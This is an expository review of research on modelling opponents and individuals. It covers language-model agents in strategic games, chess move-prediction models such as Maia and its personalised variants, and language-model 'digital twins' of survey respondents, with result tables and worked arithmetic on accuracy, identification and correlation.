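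### Language models that model their opponents

Many recent game-playing programs use a language model to reason about opponents in words. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide such reasoning into two steps, first choosing how deeply to model the other mind and then inferring the right beliefs at that depth. Deeper modelling takes more effort and can mislead, for instance by making a cooperative partner seem hostile. When they gave GPT-4o questions from two false-belief benchmarks, it almost always identified the depth each question required, so they argue that such benchmarks test only the second step. Players in a game must also choose the depth themselves.

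Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, had GPT-4o play a guessing game in which the target was 80 percent of the average guess. Its opponents were also GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step. In their method, the language model writes down how an opponent might have got from what it saw to the number it chose. The program turns these notes into a diagram of intermediate steps, drops the steps that rarely recur, and works through the diagram to predict the opponent's next choice. It also stores examples of reasoning that correctly predicted that opponent's choices. The table shows the results as Cao and colleagues added these parts one at a time.

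| Opponent model | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| Direct links from what it sees to its choice | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With rare steps removed | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| With examples from this opponent | 25.3% | 0.61 |

Accuracy and win rate did not improve in proportion. The direct links reduced the error by 12.6 points and raised the win rate by 0.15. The intermediate steps reduced the error by only another 3.3 points but raised the win rate by 0.32. In a contest with one winner, a small improvement can decide the result if it puts a player just ahead of the others. The examples from the particular opponent, the finest detail in the model, added 0.07 to the win rate. That is less than the 0.11 margin Cao and colleagues give for the full method's win rate against these opponents, and parts added last may have less left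 to improve.

They also compared their method with one that assumes opponents reason at a fixed level. Against GPT-4o without special prompting, the fixed-level method won 84 percent of games and theirs won 80 percent. Against a mixture of opponents who reasoned in different ways, the fixed-level method won 42 percent and theirs won 64 percent. The fixed-level method's weakness resembles that of the level-k player, who assumes everyone else is at the same level.

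Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, combined opponent modelling with equilibrium play. They had noticed that a language model left to reason freely made inconsistent predictions about its opponents. In one situation in a small poker game, its estimates of the chance of a particular move ranged from 10 to 90 percent. Their program therefore starts from an equilibrium strategy and gives the language model a running estimate of which of several styles, such as cautious or aggressive, the opponent is playing. This estimate combines the whole record with the most recent games. The language model also receives hypotheses about what it overlooked in similar past situations, and then decides how far to depart from equilibrium.

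The table gives average winnings per game against six styles of opponent in Leduc hold'em (poker with six cards), Liar's Dice, and Goofspiel, a bidding game.

| What the language model receives | Leduc hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
| Estimate of the opponent's style | 0.93 | 0.20 | 2.05 |
| Both, plus hypotheses from past games | 1.14 | 0.49 | 2.74 |

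On its own, a model of the opponent raised winnings by over 40 percent in Goofspiel but had no effect in Liar's Dice, where the equilibrium strategy helped much more. The full program did best in all three games, though some of its advantage may come from the hypotheses.

The full program did less well against other strong players. In Leduc hold'em it lost an average of 2.97 a game to the language model that had only the equilibrium strategy. Departing from equilibrium may have caused this loss, but the program won 0.50 a game from a separate equilibrium player that used no language model. Chen and colleagues ran only 60 games for each pairing, too few to show why the two results differ.

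### Exploiting a player that adapts

A player who adapts to an opponent also risks letting the opponent influence what the player learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) studied this risk in matching pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails, one wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they don't. They used two copies of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, and updated each copy after every 20 rounds to make its more successful choices more likely. Each copy treated the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. After training, both scored about 0 a round, as in equilibrium.

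The researchers then replaced one of the learners with a "shaper" that received a running count of past outcomes. They updated the shaper only after its opponent had learned five times, so that training rewarded it for steering what the opponent learned. After training, the shaper won 0.99 per round out of a possible 1. The opponent did no better when it started with different habits, including one close to equilibrium play.

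A separate test showed that the additional information was not enough to turn a learner into a shaper. Shaping could also help the other player. In a stag hunt, where both players do best if they both go after the larger prey, a shaper raised both players' earnings from 1.30 to 3.96 a round. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model in games with two options, so it is unclear whether larger models would be as easy to steer.

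### Hide-and-seek with known beliefs

In all these experiments, a player could succeed by finding a pattern in the opponent's moves without representing what the opponent believed. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, designed a test that distinguishes these two abilities. A seeker and a hider each choose one of two places in every round. The seeker wins 1 point if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't, and the hider gets the reverse. A match has 50 rounds, so the best possible score is 50.

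The language model's opponents are simple programs. One chooses at random but favours one place, one learns which choices have worked, and one repeats a choice after a win and changes it after a loss. The other three have a theory of mind of order 0, 1 or 2. The order-0 opponent estimates how often the language model chooses each place. The order-1 opponent treats the language model as an order-0 learner, and the order-2 opponent allows for it being either order 0 or order 1. These three update their beliefs by known rules, so the researchers can calculate what each expects the language model to do next and how likely that opponent is to choose each place as a result.

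They could therefore measure three things separately: the points the language model won, how well it forecast the opponent's choice, and how well it reported the opponent's belief. They measured the forecasts on recorded games, where the language model's answers could not affect what happened next. They scored each forecast by its squared distance from the true probability and compared that score with the score for always answering 50 percent.

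A player can forecast poorly and still play well. If the opponent will hide on the left with probability 0.9, a seeker who estimates that probability at 0.55 will look on the left, and so will a seeker who estimates it correctly. As in the earlier example of the risky offer, the choice changes only when the forecast crosses a switching point, and both of these forecasts are on the same side of it.

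Results in live games depended heavily on the opponent. The table shows the average scores of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, after 600 updates of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions and good choices.

| Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats after a win, changes after a loss | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Chooses at random, favours one place | +8.5 | +8.9 |
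| Learns which choices pay | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Order 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Order 1 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Order 2 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4, a larger model from OpenAI | −8.6 | −17.5 |

The trained model won most rounds against the opponent with the simplest pattern, roughly broke even against opponents that modelled it, and lost to GPT-5.4. Larger models were not reliably better. Against the order-2 opponent, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider, worse than the 3-billion-parameter version.

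Asking for more explicit reasoning had mixed effects. When GPT-5.4 had to state the opponent's strategy, its likely next choice and the best reply before acting, it gained 9.0 points a match as hider against the order-2 opponent, but showed no clear gain as seeker. With the same format, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored about 27 points lower as seeker and 32 lower as hider against the opponent that repeats after a win.

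In another experiment, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of the best action. Against the order-2 opponent, its average match score as seeker was −13.5 before this training and +2.3 afterwards. As hider, it still lost slightly, but its score improved by 13.2 points to −1.2. They then tested the forecasts of a version trained on similar examples, whose play had also improved. Its forecasting error fell from 0.168 to 0.131 with training, but always answering 50 percent would have given an error of 0.052. Its reports of the opponent's beliefs were also worse than that constant answer, so the training had improved its play without giving it an accurate model of the opponent.

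Training on the opponent's true probabilities produced accurate forecasts, with an error of 0.010 compared with 0.059 for the constant answer. But these forecasts relied on a description of the opponent's type and settings. In a new set of games, removing the description raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training with the description left out of half the examples reduced that error to 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training with the description in every example. Forecasts improved only for opponents of orders 1 and 2, and got worse for order 0.

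GPT-5.4 had a similar difficulty with inference. When the researchers gave it the opponent's exact rules, its forecasts were within 0.001 of the true probability at 52 of 54 points. Without the rules, it had to infer the opponent's beliefs from past moves, and the beliefs it reported had an error of 0.027, about twice the error of the constant answer. Asking it to report the belief before forecasting the move did not reliably improve the forecast.

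The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's true belief. On 54 decisions from six recorded games, it chose the best action 36 times (66.7 percent) using its own estimate of that belief and 52 times (96.3 percent) using the true one. Its forecasting error fell from 0.043 to 0.015. The better choices were worth about 0.19 points a round on average. True beliefs also led to better choices than beliefs taken from other games, so the improvement came from the content of the belief and not just from having a number.

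This large gain doesn't show that GPT-5.4 can reason deeply about another mind. If a hider believes the seeker will probably look on the left, it will probably hide on the right, so a seeker who knows that belief needs only one more step to find the best choice. Working out the belief from past moves is much harder, because several kinds of opponent may fit the same record. The 54 decisions also used fixed histories, so they don't measure how many points GPT-5.4 would win in live play, where an opponent could learn from its new choices.

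## Chess models of the average player, the skill level and the individual

Chess players leave far more evidence of how they choose than a match of hide-and-seek, which yields 50 choices between two places. The free website Lichess has recorded well over a billion chess games, with every position, every move and the time each player took. Researchers can therefore build models of chess players at several levels of detail and count how often each model predicts the move a player made.

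The coarsest of these models includes only one fact about the player, that he wants to win. A chess engine, a program that looks for the best move, can serve as this model. Dennett proposed predicting a chess computer in much the same way. A finer model predicts what players of a certain strength usually do, and the finest predicts what one person does. A player's rating measures his strength. The average rating on Lichess is about 1500, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75 percent of the time.

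### Assuming the best move

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested how well chess engines predict people's moves. They used games between players of similar rating, from 1100 to 1900, and excluded each side's first five moves, which many players know by heart. Moves chosen by Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, matched the human move 33 to 41 percent of the time. Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero that learned by playing against itself, reached 46 percent at best. A typical position offers 20 or more legal moves, so a random guess would be right about 5 percent of the time. Most of the improvement over guessing thus comes from assuming that people play good moves.

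Chess websites often weaken an engine by limiting how many moves ahead it looks, so that ordinary players can beat it. But the strongest versions of Stockfish predicted players' moves better than versions matched to the players' own strength, at almost every level, including fairly weak ones. A weakened engine may lose about as often as an average player does, but it makes different mistakes.

### A model for each skill level

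The researchers then built Maia, which uses the same type of neural network as Leela but learns from human games. The network receives a position and the last six moves by each side, and training adjusts it to give a higher probability to the move the human made. The researchers trained nine versions, each on 12 million games by players in one rating band. Each version predicted moves most accurately for players near its own band. Among the versions they list, the highest accuracy each reached ranged from 50.8 to 52.9 percent.

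Engines get much of their strength from search, working through possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added even a little search to Maia, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points. They didn't test why, but the likely reason is that search finds problems the human missed. Suppose a player can take a pawn but would lose a knight three moves later. If people at his level usually take the pawn, Maia predicts that he will. Search reveals the lost knight and shifts the prediction to a better move than the one he plays.

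Search can slightly improve predictions of human moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2022 that did this by adapting search, and reports that a search method raised the accuracy of Allie, another model of human play, from 55.7 to 55.9 percent.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the successor to Maia, tested engines and models of human play on the same positions. The table shows the percentage of moves that each predicted. The fourth row uses whichever of three Maia versions did best for each group.

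| Model | Rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, strongest version tested | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| Leela, best version tested | 40.5 | 44.5 | 48.7 | 44.5 |
| Maia 1500 for everyone | 50.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| Best of three Maias for each group | 51.5 | 52.6 | 53.2 | 52.4 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 53.3 |

Maia 1500 is roughly a model of the average player. Using it in place of the best engine raises prediction accuracy by 6.9 points, while matching the version to the player's level adds only another 1.0. Most of what Maia has learned about people therefore applies to players of every level. Any two versions also predict the same move in 65 to 79 percent of positions. But a badly matched version can be much less accurate. Maia 1100 predicts 45.9 percent of the moves of players rated over 2000, compared with 53.2 percent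 for Maia 1900.

Maia-2 is a single network that receives both players' ratings. It outperforms the best-matched Maia by 0.8 points, while its developers report a gain of "almost 2" points over one Maia used for everyone. Its predictions also change more smoothly as the rating rises. In 27 percent of positions, the probability it gives to the correct move increases with every step in rating, compared with only 1 percent for the separate Maias.

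Because Maia-2 takes both players' ratings as input, the researchers could change one while holding the other fixed. Changing the player's own rating altered the predicted move in up to 22 percent of positions, and changing the opponent's altered it in up to 6 percent. Maia-2's predictions suggest that people adjust their moves only a little to their opponent's strength.

### A model of one person

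McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, did not expect a model trained on one person's games to improve much on a model of that person's skill level. They chose 400 Lichess players who had each played at least 20,000 games, with average ratings between 1000 and 2000. They fine-tuned a copy of Maia 1900 for each player by training it further on 80 percent of that player's games. Starting from a different version of Maia made little difference.

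The researchers tested each personal model on games kept out of its training, again excluding the first five moves by each side. The personal models were on average 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the Maia model closest to the player's rating, and they were better at predicting good moves, small errors and serious blunders. This advantage lasted throughout the game, even though by the fifteenth move on each side only 0.02 percent of positions had appeared in training, so the models had not simply memorized positions.

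The gain depended on the number of games available.

| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Personal model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

A personal model trained on 1,000 games did worse than the model of the player's skill level. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which training fits the model to chance features of those particular games rather than to the player's habits. A thousand games is very little data compared with the 12 million used to train each Maia.

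### How a small gain identifies a player

The researchers also used the personal models to identify who had played a set of games. They ran all 400 models on the games and picked the player whose model predicted the most moves correctly. With 100 games by one player, this method identified the right player 98 percent of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.25 percent of the time, and a simpler method based on how much each player's moves tended to worsen their position succeeded only 1.4 percent of the time.

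The player's own model predicts only about one more move in twenty than the others do. That is a modest advantage for predicting the next move, but it adds up over thousands of moves when the task is to identify the player.

Suppose the right model predicts 55 percent of a player's moves and every other model predicts 50 percent. After 400 moves, the right model should be ahead of any given rival by about 20 correct predictions. That lead varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 14, so some of the 399 rivals will probably come out ahead. After 4,000 moves, the expected lead is ten times larger, but its standard deviation is only about three times larger because it grows with the square root of the number of moves. The table assumes 40 moves per player in each game and treats the models' successes as independent. The last two columns give the actual results.

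| Games | Moves | Expected lead | Chance variation | Identified, first five moves left out | Identified, all moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 20 | 14 | 47% | 86% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 60 | 24 | 81% | 94% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 200 | 45 | 95% | 98% |

The results for 10 games are better than this arithmetic implies. One likely reason is that all the models get many of the same easy moves right, so luck creates smaller differences between them.

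McIlroy-Young and colleagues also give a formula for a number of moves that is certain to be enough:

**m > (24/ε²) · [ln n + ln(1/δ)]**

Here n is the number of candidate players, ε is the right model's relative advantage (0.1 if it predicts 55 percent and the others 50), and δ is the acceptable chance of error. For 400 players and a 10 percent chance of error, m is about 19,900 moves. This estimate is conservative, since about 4,000 moves were enough in practice. The number of candidates has little effect on m. For 40,000 players, m is about 31,000, or 56 percent more, as long as the right model keeps the same advantage.

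Openings make identification much easier, because players tend to repeat their favourites. When each side's first fifteen moves were excluded, players were identified 55 percent of the time from 100 games and 11 percent of the time from 10. Mistakes are also distinctive. The researchers identified 98.9 percent of players from blunders alone, slightly more than from all moves. People who play under a false name may therefore be easy to recognise, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues raise as a privacy risk.

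### Twenty games instead of five thousand

Playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1 percent of Lichess players have done it, according to Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*. Their system, Maia4All, can build a useful personal model from 20 games. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers continue training Maia-2 on a set of very active players from every rating level, called prototypes. Each prototype gets a separate list of numbers describing how he or she plays, so the network learns how individuals differ.
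2. A second network compares a new player's few games with the prototypes and finds the most similar ones. A weighted average of their lists becomes the new player's first description.
3. Training on the new player's own games adjusts this list but leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

Maia4All starts from a group, as a statistician with little data on an individual would, but its group consists of people who play like the new player.

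The table shows the percentage of moves predicted for 110 players who were not prototypes.

| Model | 20 games | 500 games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, without personal data | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Maia-2, adjusted to the player | 51.9 | 52.0 |
| Trained on prototypes, starting from the player's rating | 52.5 | 53.1 |
| Trained on prototypes, starting from similar players | 53.2 | 53.7 |

Adjusting Maia-2 directly on 20 games adds only 0.4 points. With the same number of games, Maia4All adds 1.8 points, about what the older method achieved with 5,000, and most of this improvement depends on what the network learned from other people. Using 25 times as many games from the player adds only about 0.4 points more. The gain is still well short of the 4 to 5 points for players with tens of thousands of games, though the two studies used different players and baselines.

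*Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a related method, in which all players share one network and a set of possible adjustments to it. Each player has only a short "style vector", which determines how the network combines those adjustments.

Maia4All can also identify players. Given about 20 games, the network that finds similar prototypes picked the right person from 1,100 prototypes 89 percent of the time. Tang and colleagues consider this much easier than predicting a move, because the network only has to choose from a fixed list of people it has already learned to tell apart.

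### Better models at the same grain

A model can also improve without any more information about who is playing. Monroe and colleagues report that the latest version, Maia-3, predicted 57.1 percent of moves in a test of 884,049 positions, compared with 52.0 percent for Maia-2 and 51.6 percent for the nearest original Maia. *Matilda* (2026), a paper about a system that builds on Maia-3, calls Maia-3 the most accurate current predictor of human moves.

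Maia-3 still represents players only by their ratings, yet it is 5.5 points more accurate than the original Maia. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of a player's own games added no more than that in 2022. Some of the improvement comes from a better network design, which treats each square of the board as a separate item, and some comes from giving Maia-3 the seven previous positions along with the current one. Maia-2 receives only the current position. Monroe and colleagues list the original Maia as having no history in this test either, although including recent moves had raised its accuracy by 3 points in 2020.

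Recent moves help because they show what a player is trying to do. A player who has just moved two pieces towards the enemy king will probably continue the attack, whoever he is. Maia-3 is therefore a finer model of a player's changing state of mind, but not of the differences between individuals. None of these studies measures how much an ordinary player's own games would add to Maia-3. Those games might add less than they did to Maia if the recent moves already reveal some of the same habits.

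### The unknown ceiling

No model could predict every move, because people don't always make the same move in the same position. Tang and colleagues say that the ceiling on accuracy is therefore far below 100 percent, but nobody knows where it is. A ceiling based on how consistently a player chooses is hard to measure in chess, because players often meet the same position again in the opening but hardly ever after that, in the part of the game these tests cover.

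The ceiling matters for judging how much a personal model achieves. If a model raises accuracy from 52 to 57 percent, that is 63 percent of the possible improvement when the ceiling is 60 percent, but only 18 percent when the ceiling is 80 percent. Maia-3 reaches 57.1 percent on its own test using only ratings and recent positions, so the ceiling on that test is at least that high.

When people vary their play, counting correctly predicted moves also favors a model that always predicts the player's most common choice over one that varies its choices exactly as the player does. The second model's games nevertheless look more like the player's.

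Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, therefore measured style separately. They sorted moves into a 15 by 15 grid, where moves that change the board in similar ways are close together. They then calculated a distance between the player's moves and the model's by comparing how often each fell in each cell. A distance of 0 means both are spread over the grid identically. Two sets of games by the same player were 0.046 apart on average.

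They studied 16 leading players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. The table shows the averages.

| Model | Moves predicted | Distance from the player's style |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 at its highest rating level | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Adjusted to the player | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Adjusted to the player, with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |

Search made the predictions far worse but brought the overall mix of moves closer to the player's. The model with search may therefore capture style better, but Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search may simply spread the moves more evenly over the grid. The grid also describes chess very coarsely, so a model could match the player's mix of moves on it while choosing quite different moves in most positions.

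Personal data added only half a point of accuracy. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had also failed to get their usual gains when modelling grandmasters. They suggest that the strongest players usually choose nearly the best move, which favours ordinary engines over models of human play.

### Models of rivals playing each other

A personal model might predict a player's moves in recorded games but fail to reproduce what happens when two particular players meet. Hanna's *Amadeus* (preprint, September 2026) tested this with models of eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, Hikaru Nakamura and Fabiano Caruana. The eight players form 28 pairs and had played 1,609 recorded games against each other.

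Hanna trained a network of the same type as Maia-3 from scratch, without any games by the eight players. He then trained the personal models only on each player's games against people outside the group. One method of personalizing the model replaces the player's rating with a list of 128 numbers learned from the player's games. The other starts from the general model's five most likely moves and changes their probabilities to suit the player's style.

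Both methods fitted each of the eight players better with that player's own description than with anyone else's on games kept out of training. But the improvement over the general model was tiny. The first method gave the actual moves about 0.7 percent more probability on average, so a probability of 50 percent would rise to about 50.35 percent. The Maia4All figures for ordinary players with 20 games imply a larger increase, of about 5 percent over Maia-2.

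Hanna then had the models play 10,000 games for each pair, using Stockfish to make poor moves less likely. He compared these games with the real ones in two ways, by results (wins, draws and losses) and by openings. For each comparison he used the total variation distance,

**TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|**

where P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of real and simulated games with result or opening x. If the real results were 30 percent wins for one player, 50 percent draws and 20 percent losses, and the simulated ones 40, 40 and 20, the distance would be 0.10.

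The table gives the average distance over the 28 pairs, first with the general model playing both sides and then with the two personal models.

| Method | Compared by | General model | Personal models | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the rating | Results | 0.164 | 0.150 | 22 of 28 |
| Replaces the rating | Openings | 0.554 | 0.537 | 22 of 28 |
| Adjusts the likely moves | Results | 0.163 | 0.163 | 13 of 28 |
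| Adjusts the likely moves | Openings | 0.555 | 0.437 | 27 of 28 |

The first method slightly improved the match with real results. The second considerably improved the match in openings but did not improve the match with results. After seeing these figures, Hanna tried combining the two methods, which kept most of both gains.

Hanna tested whether the models had captured these particular people by comparing all 40,320 possible assignments of the eight identities with the real games. With the second method, the correct assignment matched the real openings better than any other. For results, the correct assignment ranked 143rd with the first method and 8,096th with the second. Players' choices of opening thus carried over to opponents missing from their training games, but the evidence for results is weaker.

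The samples of real games are small, with between 25 and 131 for each pair, so even a perfect model would show some distance from them. Hanna estimated this distance by treating the simulated games as the truth and drawing samples of the same size from them. For openings with the second method, chance alone would produce a distance of 0.381 for the general model and 0.319 for the personal ones. About half of the apparent improvement of 0.118 may therefore arise because the personal models' openings are easier to estimate from a small sample. This problem hardly affects the game results, but Hanna gives no margin of error for the averages.

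The simulated players also never resign or agree to a draw, though real grandmasters often do. Each model represents its opponent only by a rating. If Nakamura avoids a certain opening against Carlsen because he expects Carlsen to have prepared for it, the models can't reproduce that. Hanna can't tell how much of the remaining distance comes from such adjustments and how much from imperfect models of the individuals.

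### From prediction to winning

None of these studies shows that a personal model helps anyone win more games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues hope such models will help people learn by revealing the mistakes they are likely to make. They were not trying to exploit opponents, and they point out that a cheat gains more from knowing the best move than from predicting the opponent's next one.

A personal model could still help where the best choice depends on who the opponent is, but only if it moves the player's estimate past the point where a different choice becomes best, as with the risky offer in the first section. Suppose a trap is worth setting only if the opponent falls for it more than half the time, and the player estimates a 30 percent chance using a model of the opponent's skill level. A correct estimate from a personal model would change the player's move if it were 60 percent, but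 not if it were 45 percent.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that a player could also practise against a model of a particular opponent before a match. To test whether the personal detail helps, researchers would have to compare players who prepared this way with players who practised against a model of the opponent's skill level.

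## Language-model copies of survey respondents

Few people leave as long a record of their choices as a chess player on Lichess, but many will answer questions for a few hours for pay. Researchers now give a person's answers to a language model and ask it to respond to new questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin. A twin starts from what the language model has learned about people in general from text, much as Maia4All starts from the games of other players. The personal answers should supply the ways this person differs from others.

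### Twins from interviews and questionnaires

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made language-model copies of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewed each person by voice for about two hours about their life and their views on social issues, asking follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, questionnaire and games.

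To build a twin, the researchers put the interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the language model's prompt and told it to imitate the person. Other versions of each twin replaced the interview with demographic facts, a short self-description, or the person's other survey answers, or combined the interview with the survey answers. The researchers didn't score survey questions that overlapped heavily with the interview or with each other. The study first appeared in 2024, but the figures here come from a revised version that uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic.

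The table shows how often the twins matched people's survey answers. The last two columns rescale this rate in the two ways described in the first section, using the most common answer as the baseline and people's own consistency over two weeks as the ceiling.

| What the twin received | Answers matched | Divided by self-consistency | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (most common answer for everyone) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
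| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A demographic twin barely improves on always giving the most common answer, yet it reaches 76 percent of people's own consistency. So the 85 percent on the same scale that made an earlier version of the study well known is less impressive than it sounds. Personal detail still produces a substantial gain, as the last column shows.

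The twins kept most of this gain when the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, still matching 67.1 percent of answers. The twins also got some answers right by looking them up in the interview rather than predicting them. Participants stated the answer to about one scored question in ten during their interviews, and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work.

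In the economic games, personal detail didn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins given interviews and survey answers were off from people's choices by 0.29 on average, and twins given demographics were off by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires instead of an interview. In four sessions totaling about 2.4 hours, 2,058 US adults answered 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers held back 88 questions, which came from a shopping task and classic experiments on biased judgment, and gave the rest, with each participant's answers, to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, as text. They repeated the 88 questions in the last session to measure how consistently people answered them.

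Their measure of accuracy gives partial credit for near misses. It divides the distance between the twin's answer and the person's by the length of the scale, then subtracts the result from 1. A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 therefore scores 0.83. The twins averaged 71.7 percent, people's own repeated answers 81.7 percent, and random answers 59.2 percent. Toubia and colleagues report that the twins reached 88 percent of people's own consistency, but random answers reach 72 percent. The twins' gain over random answers was 56 percent of the gain for people's own repeated answers. The team didn't test twins given only demographics, so these figures don't show how much the personal answers contributed.

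### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The team, mostly at Columbia University, included several of the researchers behind Twin-2K-500. In total, 1,784 people from that dataset took part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as politics, privacy, hiring by algorithm and luxury goods. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article. GPT-4.1, acting as each participant's twin, then answered the same questions.

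The table gives the average accuracy, measured as in Twin-2K-500, and the average correlation. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers than others to a question had twins that also gave higher answers.

| What the language model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
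| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

(The correlation without personal data is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

Almost all the improvement in accuracy over random answers comes from the language model's general knowledge. Demographics add 0.012 to accuracy, and the answers to hundreds of further questions add 0.002, which could easily be chance (p = 0.37). But those further answers raise the correlation by more than a third.

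Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference between correlation and accuracy with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life as 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographics might both answer 3, missing by 1 point each. Twins given all the data might answer 3 and 5, which still misses by 1 point each but puts the two people in the right order. In the study that included this question, the additional data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

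Even a twin without such a shift would gain little accuracy from a weak correlation. If errors are squared before averaging, then

**average squared error = (mₜ − mₕ)² + sₜ² + sₕ² − 2 · r · sₜ · sₕ**

where mₜ and mₕ are the average answers of twins and humans, sₜ and sₕ are their standard deviations, and r is the correlation. Suppose the averages agree and people's standard deviation is 1. The error is then lowest when the twins' standard deviation equals r, and its value is 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.145 this is 0.979, and with 0.197 it is 0.961. The additional data could therefore reduce the squared error by less than 2 percent, however well the twins used it. Twins that vary more than 2r times as much as people, here 0.39 times, do worse than the same average answer for everyone. Peng and colleagues used absolute errors rather than squared ones, but the reason for the small gain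 is much the same.

The right measure depends on how the twins will be used. A company that wants to invite the most interested tenth of its customers to try a product only needs to rank them. If interest follows a normal curve, choosing by a predictor with a correlation of 0.197 yields a group whose interest is 0.35 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.25 for a correlation of 0.145, a gain that may be worth having. But to predict whether a particular customer will buy, the company needs to estimate that customer's level of interest, and the twins with all the data were hardly better at this than those with demographics.

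The company could learn how people answer on average without using twins. The twins' average answers differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations, and the researchers estimate that this makes them about as informative as asking ten people.

### Correlating across people or across questions

Park and colleagues report much higher correlations, partly because they calculated them across the questions each person answered. Suppose three people answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and a single twin stands in for all of them by giving the average answer to each question.

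| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Correlation with the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Cal | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.87 |
| Twin | 6 | 4 | 2 | |

The average correlation is 0.91, although the twin contains no information about Ann, Ben or Cal. The correlation is high because all three agree more with the first question than with the last. On each question, the twin's correlation across people counts as zero because it gives the same answer for everyone.

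The personality results in Park's study show the same effect. Twins given only demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with people's five trait scores, but they missed those scores by 0.65 points on average, the same error as giving everyone the average score. Adding the interview and survey raised the correlation to 0.86 and reduced the error to 0.47, so personal detail did improve accuracy here.

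### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also found five patterns in the twins' errors. Park and colleagues have since run related tests on their own twins, and the table compares the results.

| Distortion | Columbia twins, with survey answers | Park's twins, with interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | On average 0.175 from the model without personal data, but 0.252 from the person | Match the person on 73% of answers, the model without personal data on 64% |
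| Stereotyping | Only 0.132 from twins with demographics alone | Match the person 3.6 points more often than they match a demographic prediction |
| Uneven accuracy | Higher for people with more education and income, and for moderates | Gaps of under 3 points by education and income, no larger than in people's own consistency |
| Ideological bias | More favourable to both people and technology | Almost no liberal or conservative lean |
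| Excessive rationality | More knowledgeable and more often correct than people | No closer to people's behaviour in economic games than demographic twins |

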